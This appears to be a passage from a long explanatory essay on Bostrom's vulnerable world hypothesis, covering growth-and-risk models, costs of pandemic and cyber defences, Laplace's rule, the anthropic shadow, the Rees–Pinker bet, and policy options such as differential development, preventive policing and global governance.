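Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with β at 2, α at 1, γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2 per cent a year. With today's hazard set at about 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance slightly, by about 0.7 percentage points.

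In this illustration, nearly all output eventually goes on safety. The hazard falls by 0.4 per cent a year in the long run, but only because the share of output that people consume falls by 1.2 per cent a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is a large underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and any spending that also serves other purposes. Even so, the world would have to change a great deal to match the model.

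#### When faster growth does not help

If the hazard never falls enough for long-term survival, a temporary burst of growth does not change the eventual outcome. Faster growth can also make things worse, in two ways.

Dangerous technology may speed up while protection does not. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology raises the hazard while separate safety measures lower it on a fixed schedule, in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), *X*, the total hazard over all time, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, *X* is infinite and the chance is zero. Nielsen expects something like this from superintelligent AI, because new threats would appear as fast as technology advances, while many defences need coordination across society and can improve only as fast as institutions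 change.

Growth can also add to the danger if the risk comes from developing technologies rather than from having them, as when people draw balls from Bostrom's urn. Suppose doubling the speed of development multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. Development then takes half as long, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because people run the same experiments sooner. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk by about 41 per cent. ζ might exceed 1 because people who run many experiments at once take less care with each. Good policy can soften this effect, since a society that sees more danger may spend more on safety.

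In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), this rate is finite when hurried experiments are disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technologies pose any risk.

In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader of the first version thought that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, existential risk would drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. That seems too hopeful while thousands of nuclear warheads exist. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the 2020 model linked risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. The 2024 model links risk directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner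 believe this answers Thorstad's objection.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if the risk has yet to peak and the peak is very high. Suppose that stopping now would hold the hazard at 0.01 per cent a year, while going on would mean a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe (an *X* of 0.5) before the world became safe. The total risk from stopping would overtake the risk from going on after 5,000 years. So whether the commenter is right depends on how far ahead people want to look, as well as on the height of the peak.

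The models make a good case against slowing everything down forever, but they give little support to speeding everything up now, because they do not show whether protection would speed up too or whether anyone would pay for it.

### What protection costs

Fire is the best example of a society paying heavily for protection. The $300 billion or more that fire was costing the United States each year by 2014 comes to over $900 per person. Nielsen points out that people protected their surroundings, partly by detecting fires early, and did not try to make matches safe. (The study he cites is called *Total Cost of Fire in the United States*, so the figure may include damage as well as protection.)

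The researcher Carl Shulman argued for treating disease similarly in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020). DNA sequencing is becoming so cheap that countries could look for unfamiliar pathogens in sewage, hospitals and eventually buildings' air systems. Widespread testing could then find infected people before they passed the disease on. When the Italian town of Vò tested everyone for Covid-19 in 2020, 3 per cent of people had it, and ten days later only 0.3 per cent did. Physical barriers and sterilisation could protect everyone else, and robots could do work that would expose people to infection.

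Shulman likes these measures because they work against pathogens nobody has seen before and give attackers little help. But research on vaccines against particular engineered viruses could also show people how to make those viruses.

Full protection would be expensive. Shulman gives the cost of laboratories at the highest biosafety level as $700 to $1,200 per square foot, and living space in India as about 100 square feet per person. Giving 340 million Americans that much space at $1,000 per square foot would cost $34 trillion, roughly a year of the country's output. Mass production could make it several times cheaper. He guesses that some rich countries could manage it with years of warning and an effort like the Second World War's, but he doesn't expect governments to spend so much on a speculative danger unless they become far richer.

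More recent proposals are much cheaper. In *The four pillars* (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compares protection against inhaled pathogens. A surgical mask costs 5 to 10 cents and reduces the amount the wearer inhales by a factor of less than 10. A reusable rubber respirator costs $20 to $80 and reduces it by a factor of 100 to more than 1,000. When two people meet and both wear respirators, the factors multiply, so two respirators that each provide a 100-fold reduction together provide a 10,000-fold reduction.

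Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the respirators could fall in price to $5 or $10 each and that they keep for 20 years. One for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would then cost $41 billion to $82 billion, or $2 billion to $4 billion a year over 20 years. That annual cost is about 1 per cent of what fire costs the United States each year.

But respirators protect people only if they put them on before being infected, so the plan also needs early detection. People would have to wear them for long periods and still find a way to eat and sleep. Snyder-Beattie focuses on airborne spread because rich countries have already greatly reduced the spread of disease by other routes, such as dirty water. That is reasonable for an ordinary virus, but mirror bacteria might also spread through soil and food.

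Cleaner indoor air would protect people who weren't wearing protective equipment. One method is far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills microbes and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal lamps. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a test in which far-UVC cleaned the air in a room as well as 184 complete air changes an hour would have. American health authorities recommend at least five an hour in workplaces.

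*Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that ideal use of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light in all American public buildings would reduce the spread of respiratory diseases by 30 to 75 per cent, with a middle estimate of 52.5 per cent. Applied to the whole world, and to the earlier example of a virus that spreads to three people from each case and kills 20 per cent of those it infects, those figures give:

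| Reduction in spread | Eventually infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 per cent | 1.5 billion (19 per cent) |
| 30 per cent | 82 per cent | 1.3 billion (16 per cent) |
| 52.5 per cent | 53 per cent | 870 million (11 per cent) |
| 75 per cent | Very few, because the outbreak dies out | Very few |

The middle estimate brings the death toll below Bostrom's threshold but does not stop the outbreak. That would take a reduction of more than two-thirds, so cleaner air would need to be combined with respirators or testing. The cost of cleaner air is also uncertain. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* discusses an estimate of $120 billion to $420 billion for improving the air in American public buildings. The reviewer guesses that, on a narrow definition of "public", this would control less than 10 per cent of transmission. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, which produced the estimate,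 think current systems cost too much for wide use, though the price could fall.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this kind of defence into a general programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, calling it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as clean air, secure software and local energy supplies, preferably ones that don't depend on a central authority. This would avoid the danger in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, where only the dangerous technology speeds up.

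Buterin, a leading advocate of building defences quickly, accepted in a January 2025 update that they might not be ready in time for superintelligent AI. To give defences more time, he suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that was not enough, having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

### Who pays for it

Respirators for everyone would be cheap compared with fire safety, but Snyder-Beattie hopes, more immediately, that philanthropists will buy enough for essential workers. As Nielsen points out, markets supply safety well only when customers notice harm at once and suffer it themselves, which helps to explain why markets have not supplied respirators for everyone.

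Aviation is Nielsen's main example of a market that works. After several De Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, broke apart in the air in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin. Boeing lost billions of dollars after faults in the 737 MAX led to crashes, which Nielsen takes as a sign that the system punishes unsafe products.

Nielsen also asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate. Nielsen thinks this shows how strong market demand for safety is in aviation. It also shows that customers buy only as much safety as they want, even when they are the ones in danger.

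An engineered pandemic would also cause harm quickly and visibly, but it would harm everyone, and companies might have no earlier disaster to learn from. A firm that cleaned the air in its offices would pay the whole cost and get only a little of the benefit.

In their growth models, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs the benefits of safety to the whole society. Rich people may want more safety, but wealth alone does not make them pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Fire safety spread partly because laws required it. If governments don't also require protection against rarer dangers, the hazard may not fall as countries get richer.

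### Two head starts in 2026

Two recent events show what defenders can do when they learn of a danger first. In both, AI discovered weaknesses faster than people were used to fixing them, though neither event involved a recipe for ruin.

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company first gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had about two months before the public could use a model of that class.

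A head start of this kind lets defenders search before attackers have the same tools, so it can avoid the early stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when extra effort helps attackers. But the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Mythos's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, and that its gains in finding them were less certain. If so, flaws that defenders know about but haven't fixed become more dangerous, and installing repairs quickly matters as much as finding flaws quickly.

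In June allied intelligence agencies warned of AI-powered attacks within months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare. The companies still thought that quick action during "the defenders' window" could make computers much more secure. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) adds that OpenAI had just admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

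This fits Nielsen's account fairly well. Anthropic had a commercial reason to be careful, since the public would have quickly blamed it for attacks that used its model. A hospital or water company has less reason to spend heavily on security, because patients and households bear much of the harm when its systems fail.

The second case was in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not publish their methods or name the systems affected. Both companies had planned to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards in several years' time, but they brought the switch forward to the first half of 2027.

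They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Official notices three days earlier were harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reported that three federal agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

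The defenders had an unusual advantage because a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years developing the new standards to guard against quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses, so they also protected against a danger that few people had expected. If researchers had been starting from nothing in December, the methods would have had to stay secret for years instead of months.

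Secrecy may not last that long. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, and both acknowledge that laboratories in other countries are doing the same research. Szilard faces a similar difficulty in Bostrom's story, except that a weak encryption method can be replaced, unlike glass and metal. But a replacement cannot protect messages that were encrypted with the weak method and that somebody has already copied and stored.

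The replacement also needs testing, because newer mathematics is not always safer. In July Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Researchers found the flaw before anyone depended on the design, so no working system was affected.

### Computers, bodies and cities

Software is unusually easy to repair. A company can test a patch on a copy of the system, send it to millions of machines at almost no cost, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The defender often has the source code, which an attacker may lack, and can replace a component that can't be fixed.

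Even so, a switch of cryptographic standards takes months or years, because everyone who communicates has to support the new method. Old equipment in hospitals and water plants may be impossible to update without replacing it. Bitcoin, which relies on an older kind of cryptography to prove who owns what, has no central authority that could order its users to change. (Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether their findings affect it.)

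Nobody can redesign the human immune system in this way. In the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists had the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and the first widely tested vaccines in December. A year later, only a little over half the world's population had received a dose. That was very fast by historical standards, but a virus like the one in the table could have infected most people before then. Respirators and clean air avoid some of this delay because people can prepare them before they know what the pathogen is.

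Cities are even harder to protect. Tabarrok suggested blast-resistant buildings as a defence against easy nuclear weapons, but many buildings last fifty years or more. Replacing them would take decades even after engineers had a good design, whereas Bostrom's easy bombs would be usable as soon as the method leaked.

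## Which view should be the starting assumption

Nobody knows whether recipes for ruin exist or whether defences against them would be ready in time, so governments and researchers have to assume something. In practice they assume that the world is friendly, which Nielsen calls the "incumbent position". He thinks this assumption made sense while even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but that the last hundred years of science should make people seriously consider that it is wrong.

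Some people assume the world is friendly without having examined the question. Nielsen has noticed that the best arguments against existential risk from superintelligent AI come from people who are very worried about it, and he suspects that most people who dismiss the risk have never examined it. That may be a little unfair, since people who don't believe in a danger seldom write about it at length, even if they have thought about it.

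Some evidence supports the friendly assumption. Rees (2021) says in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with Pinker, that average life expectancy rose by seven years in the previous 25. Premature death still takes 1.65 billion years of life annually, and illness and disability take another 853 million years of healthy life, so there is still much to gain. People once recoiled from vaccination, anaesthesia and in-vitro fertilisation, which suggests that unease about a new technology is a poor guide to its danger. Bostrom agrees that stopping technological development altogether would do enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe.

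Restrictions therefore cause a nearly certain loss, while the disaster they might prevent is speculative. But the certain loss can still be the smaller one. Suppose a rule delays by one year a medical advance that would cut those annual losses by 1 per cent. The delay would mean losing about 25 million years of healthy life. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold would kill 1.23 billion people, and if they had 40 years left on average, about 49 billion years of life would be lost. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than about one in 2,000.

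### What a run of harmless inventions implies

One of Pinker's reasons for betting against Rees on a biological disaster was that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession quantifies this reasoning. If *s* out of *n* trials have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Count an invention as a success if it is not a recipe for ruin, and suppose again that there have been 100,000 important inventions, all successes. The chance that the next one is also a success is then 100,001/100,002, so the chance that it is a recipe for ruin is about one in 100,000.

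That is reassuring for one invention but not for a long series. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next *m* inventions are all harmless is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about 50 per cent for another 100,000 inventions.

This gloomy figure depends on an assumption that Laplace made before looking at any evidence, that every possible rate of failure is equally likely. Other assumptions give very different forecasts from the same record:

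| Assumption before seeing the record | Chance that the next 100,000 inventions include a recipe for ruin |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely | 50 per cent |
| The rate is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from one in a billion up to one | 8 per cent |
| There is a 50 per cent chance that the rate is exactly zero, and otherwise every rate is equally likely | 1 in 200,000 |

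The record counts against Laplace's assumption, under which an unbroken run of 100,000 successes had only about one chance in 100,000. The record hardly helps us choose between the other two assumptions, because the run had similar chances under them, about 42 and 50 per cent. Yet their forecasts differ by a factor of 16,000.

All three calculations also treat past and future inventions as alike. Most past inventions, such as ploughs, dyes and looms, could never have been recipes for ruin. If only 1,000 inventions, say in genetics and related fields, resemble the ones still to come, the chance of ruin from the next one rises to about one in 1,000 under Laplace's rule. Rees argues that the worst possible catastrophe grows as science gives people more power, so a long series of gains may end in a sudden loss. Deutsch expects the risk to fall instead. The rule can't settle this disagreement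 because people must first decide which past inventions are relevant.

### The anthropic shadow

The historical record is also one-sided, because nobody would be left to report a discovery that killed everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom made the same point about the Earth's survival.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, use their title phrase for the part of possible history that observers can't see because it would have prevented them from existing. They were concerned mainly with natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In their example, a huge eruption has a 50 per cent chance (*P*) of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance (*Q*) of surviving it. If people are alive at the end, the chance that an eruption happened is

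*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 / 0.55,

or about 9 per cent. Survivors who relied on their own history would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't support any confident estimate for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out important evidence, namely that people have survived. Suppose they look back over 11 million years and find one eruption. They might live on a dangerous planet, where the chance of an eruption is one in two per million years, or on a safer one, where it is one in 11. On both planets, people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption.

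- The chance of surviving all 11 million years is about 0.14 per cent on the dangerous planet and 39 per cent on the safer one, so survival favours the safer planet by about 280 to 1.
- Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely on the dangerous planet. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the safer planet by about 72 to 1.

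Thomas concludes that, with a long enough record, the frequency people observe is a good estimate of the true rate. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. The Martian can use ordinary statistics, and Thomas argues that a human with the same facts should reach the same answer. He admits that this argument takes a side in a philosophical dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Still, his reply seems right for hazards with a steady rate.

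It would also strengthen one of the arguments about particle colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation because they thought survival alone was no evidence against vacuum decay. Their method gives an average time between such events of at least 2.5 billion years, with 95 per cent confidence. Thomas calculates that counting the universe's 13.7 billion years of survival as evidence raises this lower bound to 4.5 billion years.

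If he is right, a long run of harmless inventions is ordinary evidence, and its main weakness is that future inventions may be different. Even if he is wrong, the anthropic shadow hides only disasters that kill nearly everyone. If a technology had killed 15 per cent of today's population, some seven billion people would have survived to remember it. Either way, then, the absence of such a disaster is good evidence about whether past inventions fit Bostrom's ordinary hypothesis.

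### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees bet that a single instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Rees says he fervently hoped to lose the bet, which Pinker accepted in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

Covid-19 easily passed a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed at once to wait, because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

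According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Pinker and Rees agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explained that the original terms were too vague to settle, so he and Rees adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The answer was no, so Pinker won under that rule.

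He didn't think this settled the science. He had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had come to favor a leak. So both men thought the event Rees predicted had probably happened. Ridley thought Rees deserved to win, and blamed the result on agencies that had expressed no view.

The dispute has continued since. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, though with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the true origin. An expert group at the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed to animals, though the organisation's head said that all hypotheses must remain open. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reports that the argument then revived when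 the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, a former health official, were released.

Even an undisputed win for Pinker would have been weak evidence for his view. Suppose Rees's view of the world implied a 30 per cent chance of such an event by the deadline and Pinker's implied 3 per cent. The odds in favour of Pinker's view would rise by a factor of only about 1.4 (0.97/0.70) if no such event happened, whereas the odds in favour of Rees's view would rise tenfold if one did. An event would therefore be much stronger evidence than its absence, but investigators haven't been able to confirm or rule one out.

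A million casualties is also less than a thousandth of the deaths needed to meet Bostrom's threshold. And even if the virus did leak from a laboratory, a terrible accident caused by professionals would not show that a small group with ordinary resources could do the same on purpose.

### The silent sky

Other civilisations, if there are any, might provide a larger sample. The galaxy is old and contains more than 100 billion stars, but astronomers have found no sign of anyone else. Sotos suggested that biotechnology might explain this silence, which is what we would expect if every advanced species found a recipe for ruin and used it. Sagan thought it premature to despair, and pointed out that we might be one of the first technical civilisations. Others have suggested that the distances are too great to cross, that civilisations choose to stay at home or keep quiet, or that astronomers have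 searched too little of the sky.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations needs no special explanation. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying their best guesses for several factors, such as how many stars have planets and how often life begins on a suitable one. This makes the answer look far more certain than it is. The paper's simplified example has nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the nine averages by 100 billion stars gives 100 civilisations, which makes an empty galaxy seem almost impossible. But if the factors vary independently over their full range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few very low values can bring the expected number close to zero.

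Our uncertainty about how likely life is to arise spans many orders of magnitude. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" takes into account that we have detected no alien civilizations, and puts the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent. For the whole observable universe, the range is 39 to 85 per cent.

If no other civilisation has ever existed, the silence is no evidence about what happens to civilisations. Self-destruction would also have to be almost universal to explain the silence. If 1,000 civilisations had arisen nearby and each had a 1 per cent chance of lasting long enough for us to notice it, we would expect about ten to have lasted, and the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. The silence is therefore modest evidence, at most, for the strict hypothesis about existential catastrophe. It is hardly any evidence for Bostrom's ordinary hypothesis,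 because a civilisation that lost 15 per cent of its people could recover and spread later.

### Why training shapes intuition

With so little direct evidence, people rely on intuition. Nielsen thinks experts acquire "bundles of intuition" over thousands of hours of training that largely determine whether recipes for ruin seem likely to them. Physicists, chemists and biologists repeatedly see simple rules produce astonishing results, such as fire, superfluids and nuclear chain reactions. Security experts spend their careers finding weaknesses that designers missed. Economists study scarcity and how people respond to incentives, which Nielsen says physicists often understand poorly.

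The pattern has exceptions. Deutsch, a leading optimist, is a physicist, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner take existential risk very seriously in their economic models. But if Nielsen is even partly right, people have reason to be less confident in their view if a different education would probably have led them to the opposite one, unless they know something relevant that the other side doesn't.

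Experts often know something relevant, but only about part of the problem. A physicist's examples are relevant to whether a cheap and terrible weapon could exist. An economist may know more about whether anyone would pay to develop it, and how quickly people would pay for protection. Nielsen noticed a similar gap among climate scientists, some of whom understood warming well but seemed to know little about ways of capturing carbon. Simply averaging the experts' overall opinions would therefore be a mistake. Each deserves more weight on the part they have studied, and most should be less confident about the rest. Nielsen also warns that many of the firmest believers in danger from superintelligent AI take their intuitions from science fiction, where a story can be plausible without being true.

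### What could count as a test

The statement "a recipe for ruin exists" is easier to prove than to disprove. One working example would prove it, but no finite search could disprove it, because some designs would always remain untried. A theory can sometimes rule out designs without testing each one, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual-motion machines. Physicists also used calculations to rule out setting fire to the atmosphere. But nobody has a theory that covers all possible technologies, and it is hard to imagine one that could cover pathogens.

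The vulnerable world hypothesis is a larger claim and even harder to test. Nielsen adds that it matters most before anyone has tested it, because the clearest test would be the disaster itself.

People can still test narrower claims that have a date attached. They can predict, for example, how many beginners will complete a laboratory procedure with next year's tools, or how many months the next vaccine will take to develop. Rees and Pinker made such a bet and had trouble settling it, which shows that bettors also need to agree on what happens if nobody can establish the cause.

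### Choosing without knowing

A decision about precautions doesn't have to wait for proof. Suppose that in a vulnerable world, carrying on as now leads to devastation. Bostrom's economic threshold is the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so devastation costs at least five years of world output. Suppose also that precautions cost 1 per cent of output for 20 years, or 0.2 years of output in total, and halve the chance of devastation. The expected costs, in years of world output, are:

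| Policy | If the world is vulnerable | If the world is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 5 | 0 |
| Take precautions | 2.7 | 0.2 |

If *p* is the probability that the world is vulnerable, carrying on costs 5*p* on average and precautions cost 0.2 + 2.5*p*. Precautions are worthwhile if *p* is above 8 per cent. More generally, a precaution that costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of an expected loss *L* is worthwhile if

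*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

The answer depends heavily on what people fear and what they propose to do about it. Sweeping limits on research that cost 10 per cent of output for 20 years would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 80 per cent. If the danger were extinction, and people valued avoiding it at 1,000 years of output, the same limits would be worthwhile at any *p* above 0.4 per cent.

If a precaution could cause a disaster comparable to the one it is meant to prevent, such as permanent stagnation or a tyranny that never ends, the danger must be likely enough to justify it, however large the possible loss. If the limits on research had a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster in either kind of world, *p* would have to be above 2.4 per cent to justify them in the extinction example. That minimum could never fall below 2 per cent, however highly people valued survival, because valuing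 it more would add equally to the loss from both disasters.

People who propose sweeping restrictions have more to prove than people who propose modest protection. Respirators for everyone on Earth, for example, would cost at most $82 billion on the earlier estimate, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output. If they removed only a tenth of the expected loss from devastation, they would be worthwhile for anyone who put the probability of a vulnerable world above 0.2 per cent.

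## What each answer implies for science policy, surveillance and world government

People with very different views of the world could agree to buy respirators at that price. They would find it much harder to agree on what scientists may study, how closely governments may watch people, or whether any authority should have power over states. Even people who accept the same facts about today's technology can want opposite policies, because they expect scientists to discover different things next.

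### Banning products or limiting research

Someone who thinks the world is friendly can keep research open and restrict harmful products one by one. Leaded petrol shows how this works and how slow it can be. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Lead harmed a great many people in that time, but each tank of fuel did little damage, doctors could measure lead in blood, and oil companies had other ways to stop engines knocking. Governments have dealt with asbestos in much the same way, and some still allow it. Nobody needed to restrict the underlying chemistry in either case.

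In a vulnerable world, governments might have to limit research before it had harmed anyone. Because this is possible, Nielsen doubts that open, aggressive basic research should continue forever. He hasn't decided what should replace it or when, but he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of science and liberal institutions.

Governments have tried to control knowledge before, with mixed results. Since 1946, American law has treated all information about nuclear weapon design as secret until officials release it, whoever thought of it. Since 1951, defence agencies have been able to block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but inventors can avoid this by not applying for one. Agencies tried and failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. Bostrom notes that when some scientists wanted to hold back results on bird flu, the public argument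 drew more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

Szilard faces much the same difficulty in Bostrom's story, because warning people spreads the secret. An early warning reveals less. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could speak openly because nobody was close to making them. But the earlier the warning, the weaker the evidence that the danger is real, which makes limits on research hardest to justify at the stage when they are safest to impose.

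### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. He thinks the first two can give only partial protection.

Halting technology altogether would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and ruinous. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. He would have researchers avoid biological weapons and any form of climate engineering that one person could carry out alone. He thinks they should think twice before improving DNA synthesis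 machines, and should work instead on projects such as monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

Scientists sometimes argue that they may as well make a dangerous discovery because somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to when the discovery happened, it would be a waste of time and money.

Differential development gains time, and how much that helps depends on whether a defence is coming. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a good defence in 30, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster in each year between. Civilisation then has a 67 per cent chance of avoiding disaster until the defence arrives. Delaying the danger by five years and bringing the defence forward by five halves the gap and raises the chance to 82 per cent. But if no defence is possible, the delay only postpones the danger, and at 2 per cent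 a year disaster eventually becomes almost certain. Bostrom accepts that differential development can't by itself solve a lasting vulnerability, where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps its advantage even at technological maturity.

Nielsen adds that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make markets favour protective technologies. Economists' usual answer is to tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. Suppose a line of research has a one in a million chance of killing 1.23 billion people. That is 1,230 expected deaths, and if each counts as a loss of $10 million, the tax would be $12.3 billion, enough to end almost any project. If the chance were one in a trillion, the tax would be $12,300. Nobody can estimate such odds well enough to choose between the two, so this tax works better for pollution than for recipes for ruin.

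Changing motives has little effect on Type-1 vulnerabilities, where mass destruction becomes easy. If one person can cause the destruction, reducing the number of willing people achieves nothing unless it falls to zero. In the comments on his essay *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) considers altering human genes or culture so that nobody would want to destroy humanity. He answers that evolution already gave people a strong drive to survive, and every culture teaches them not to murder, yet suicides and murders still happen. Genes and culture keep suicide and murder rare, but not rare enough to be safe if eight billion people could each destroy everyone.

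Motives matter more when only a few states can cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks a world where striking first was safe would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing a few governments' attitudes is hard, but easier than changing those of nearly everyone who wants mass destruction.

For harms that build up from many small acts (Type-2b), he imagines an act that saves each person some share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of us. If people became altruistic enough to raise that threshold to 2 per cent, the change would prevent disaster only where the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent, and larger savings would still lead to disaster.

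### Policing and global governance

Bostrom's other two routes are much more powerful, and they address different vulnerabilities. The table gives his reasoning, except in the Type-0 row, which partly extends it.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy | The main remedy, since some people ignore any threat of punishment | Makes reluctant states police their own territory |
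| Type-2a: powerful states have reasons to destroy | Little direct help, and stronger states may fight worse wars | The main remedy, through enforced disarmament and settled disputes |
| Type-2b: many small harms add up | Usually unnecessary, because authorities can punish polluters later | Makes every state do its share |
| Type-0: a hidden risk surprises everyone | Little help | Can hold back reckless developers, but can't reveal a risk nobody has noticed |

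Policing at home can't replace authority over states. A government that could see everything its citizens did might still launch a nuclear first strike, and Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Global governance can't always replace policing either. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused surveillance to protect a constitutional right to privacy.

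He thinks the two together could stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue research. For the purposes of this argument, the global authority could be a single superpower rather than a democratic federation, as long as it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and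 can hide people's identities until an investigation requires them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else governments might use the system.

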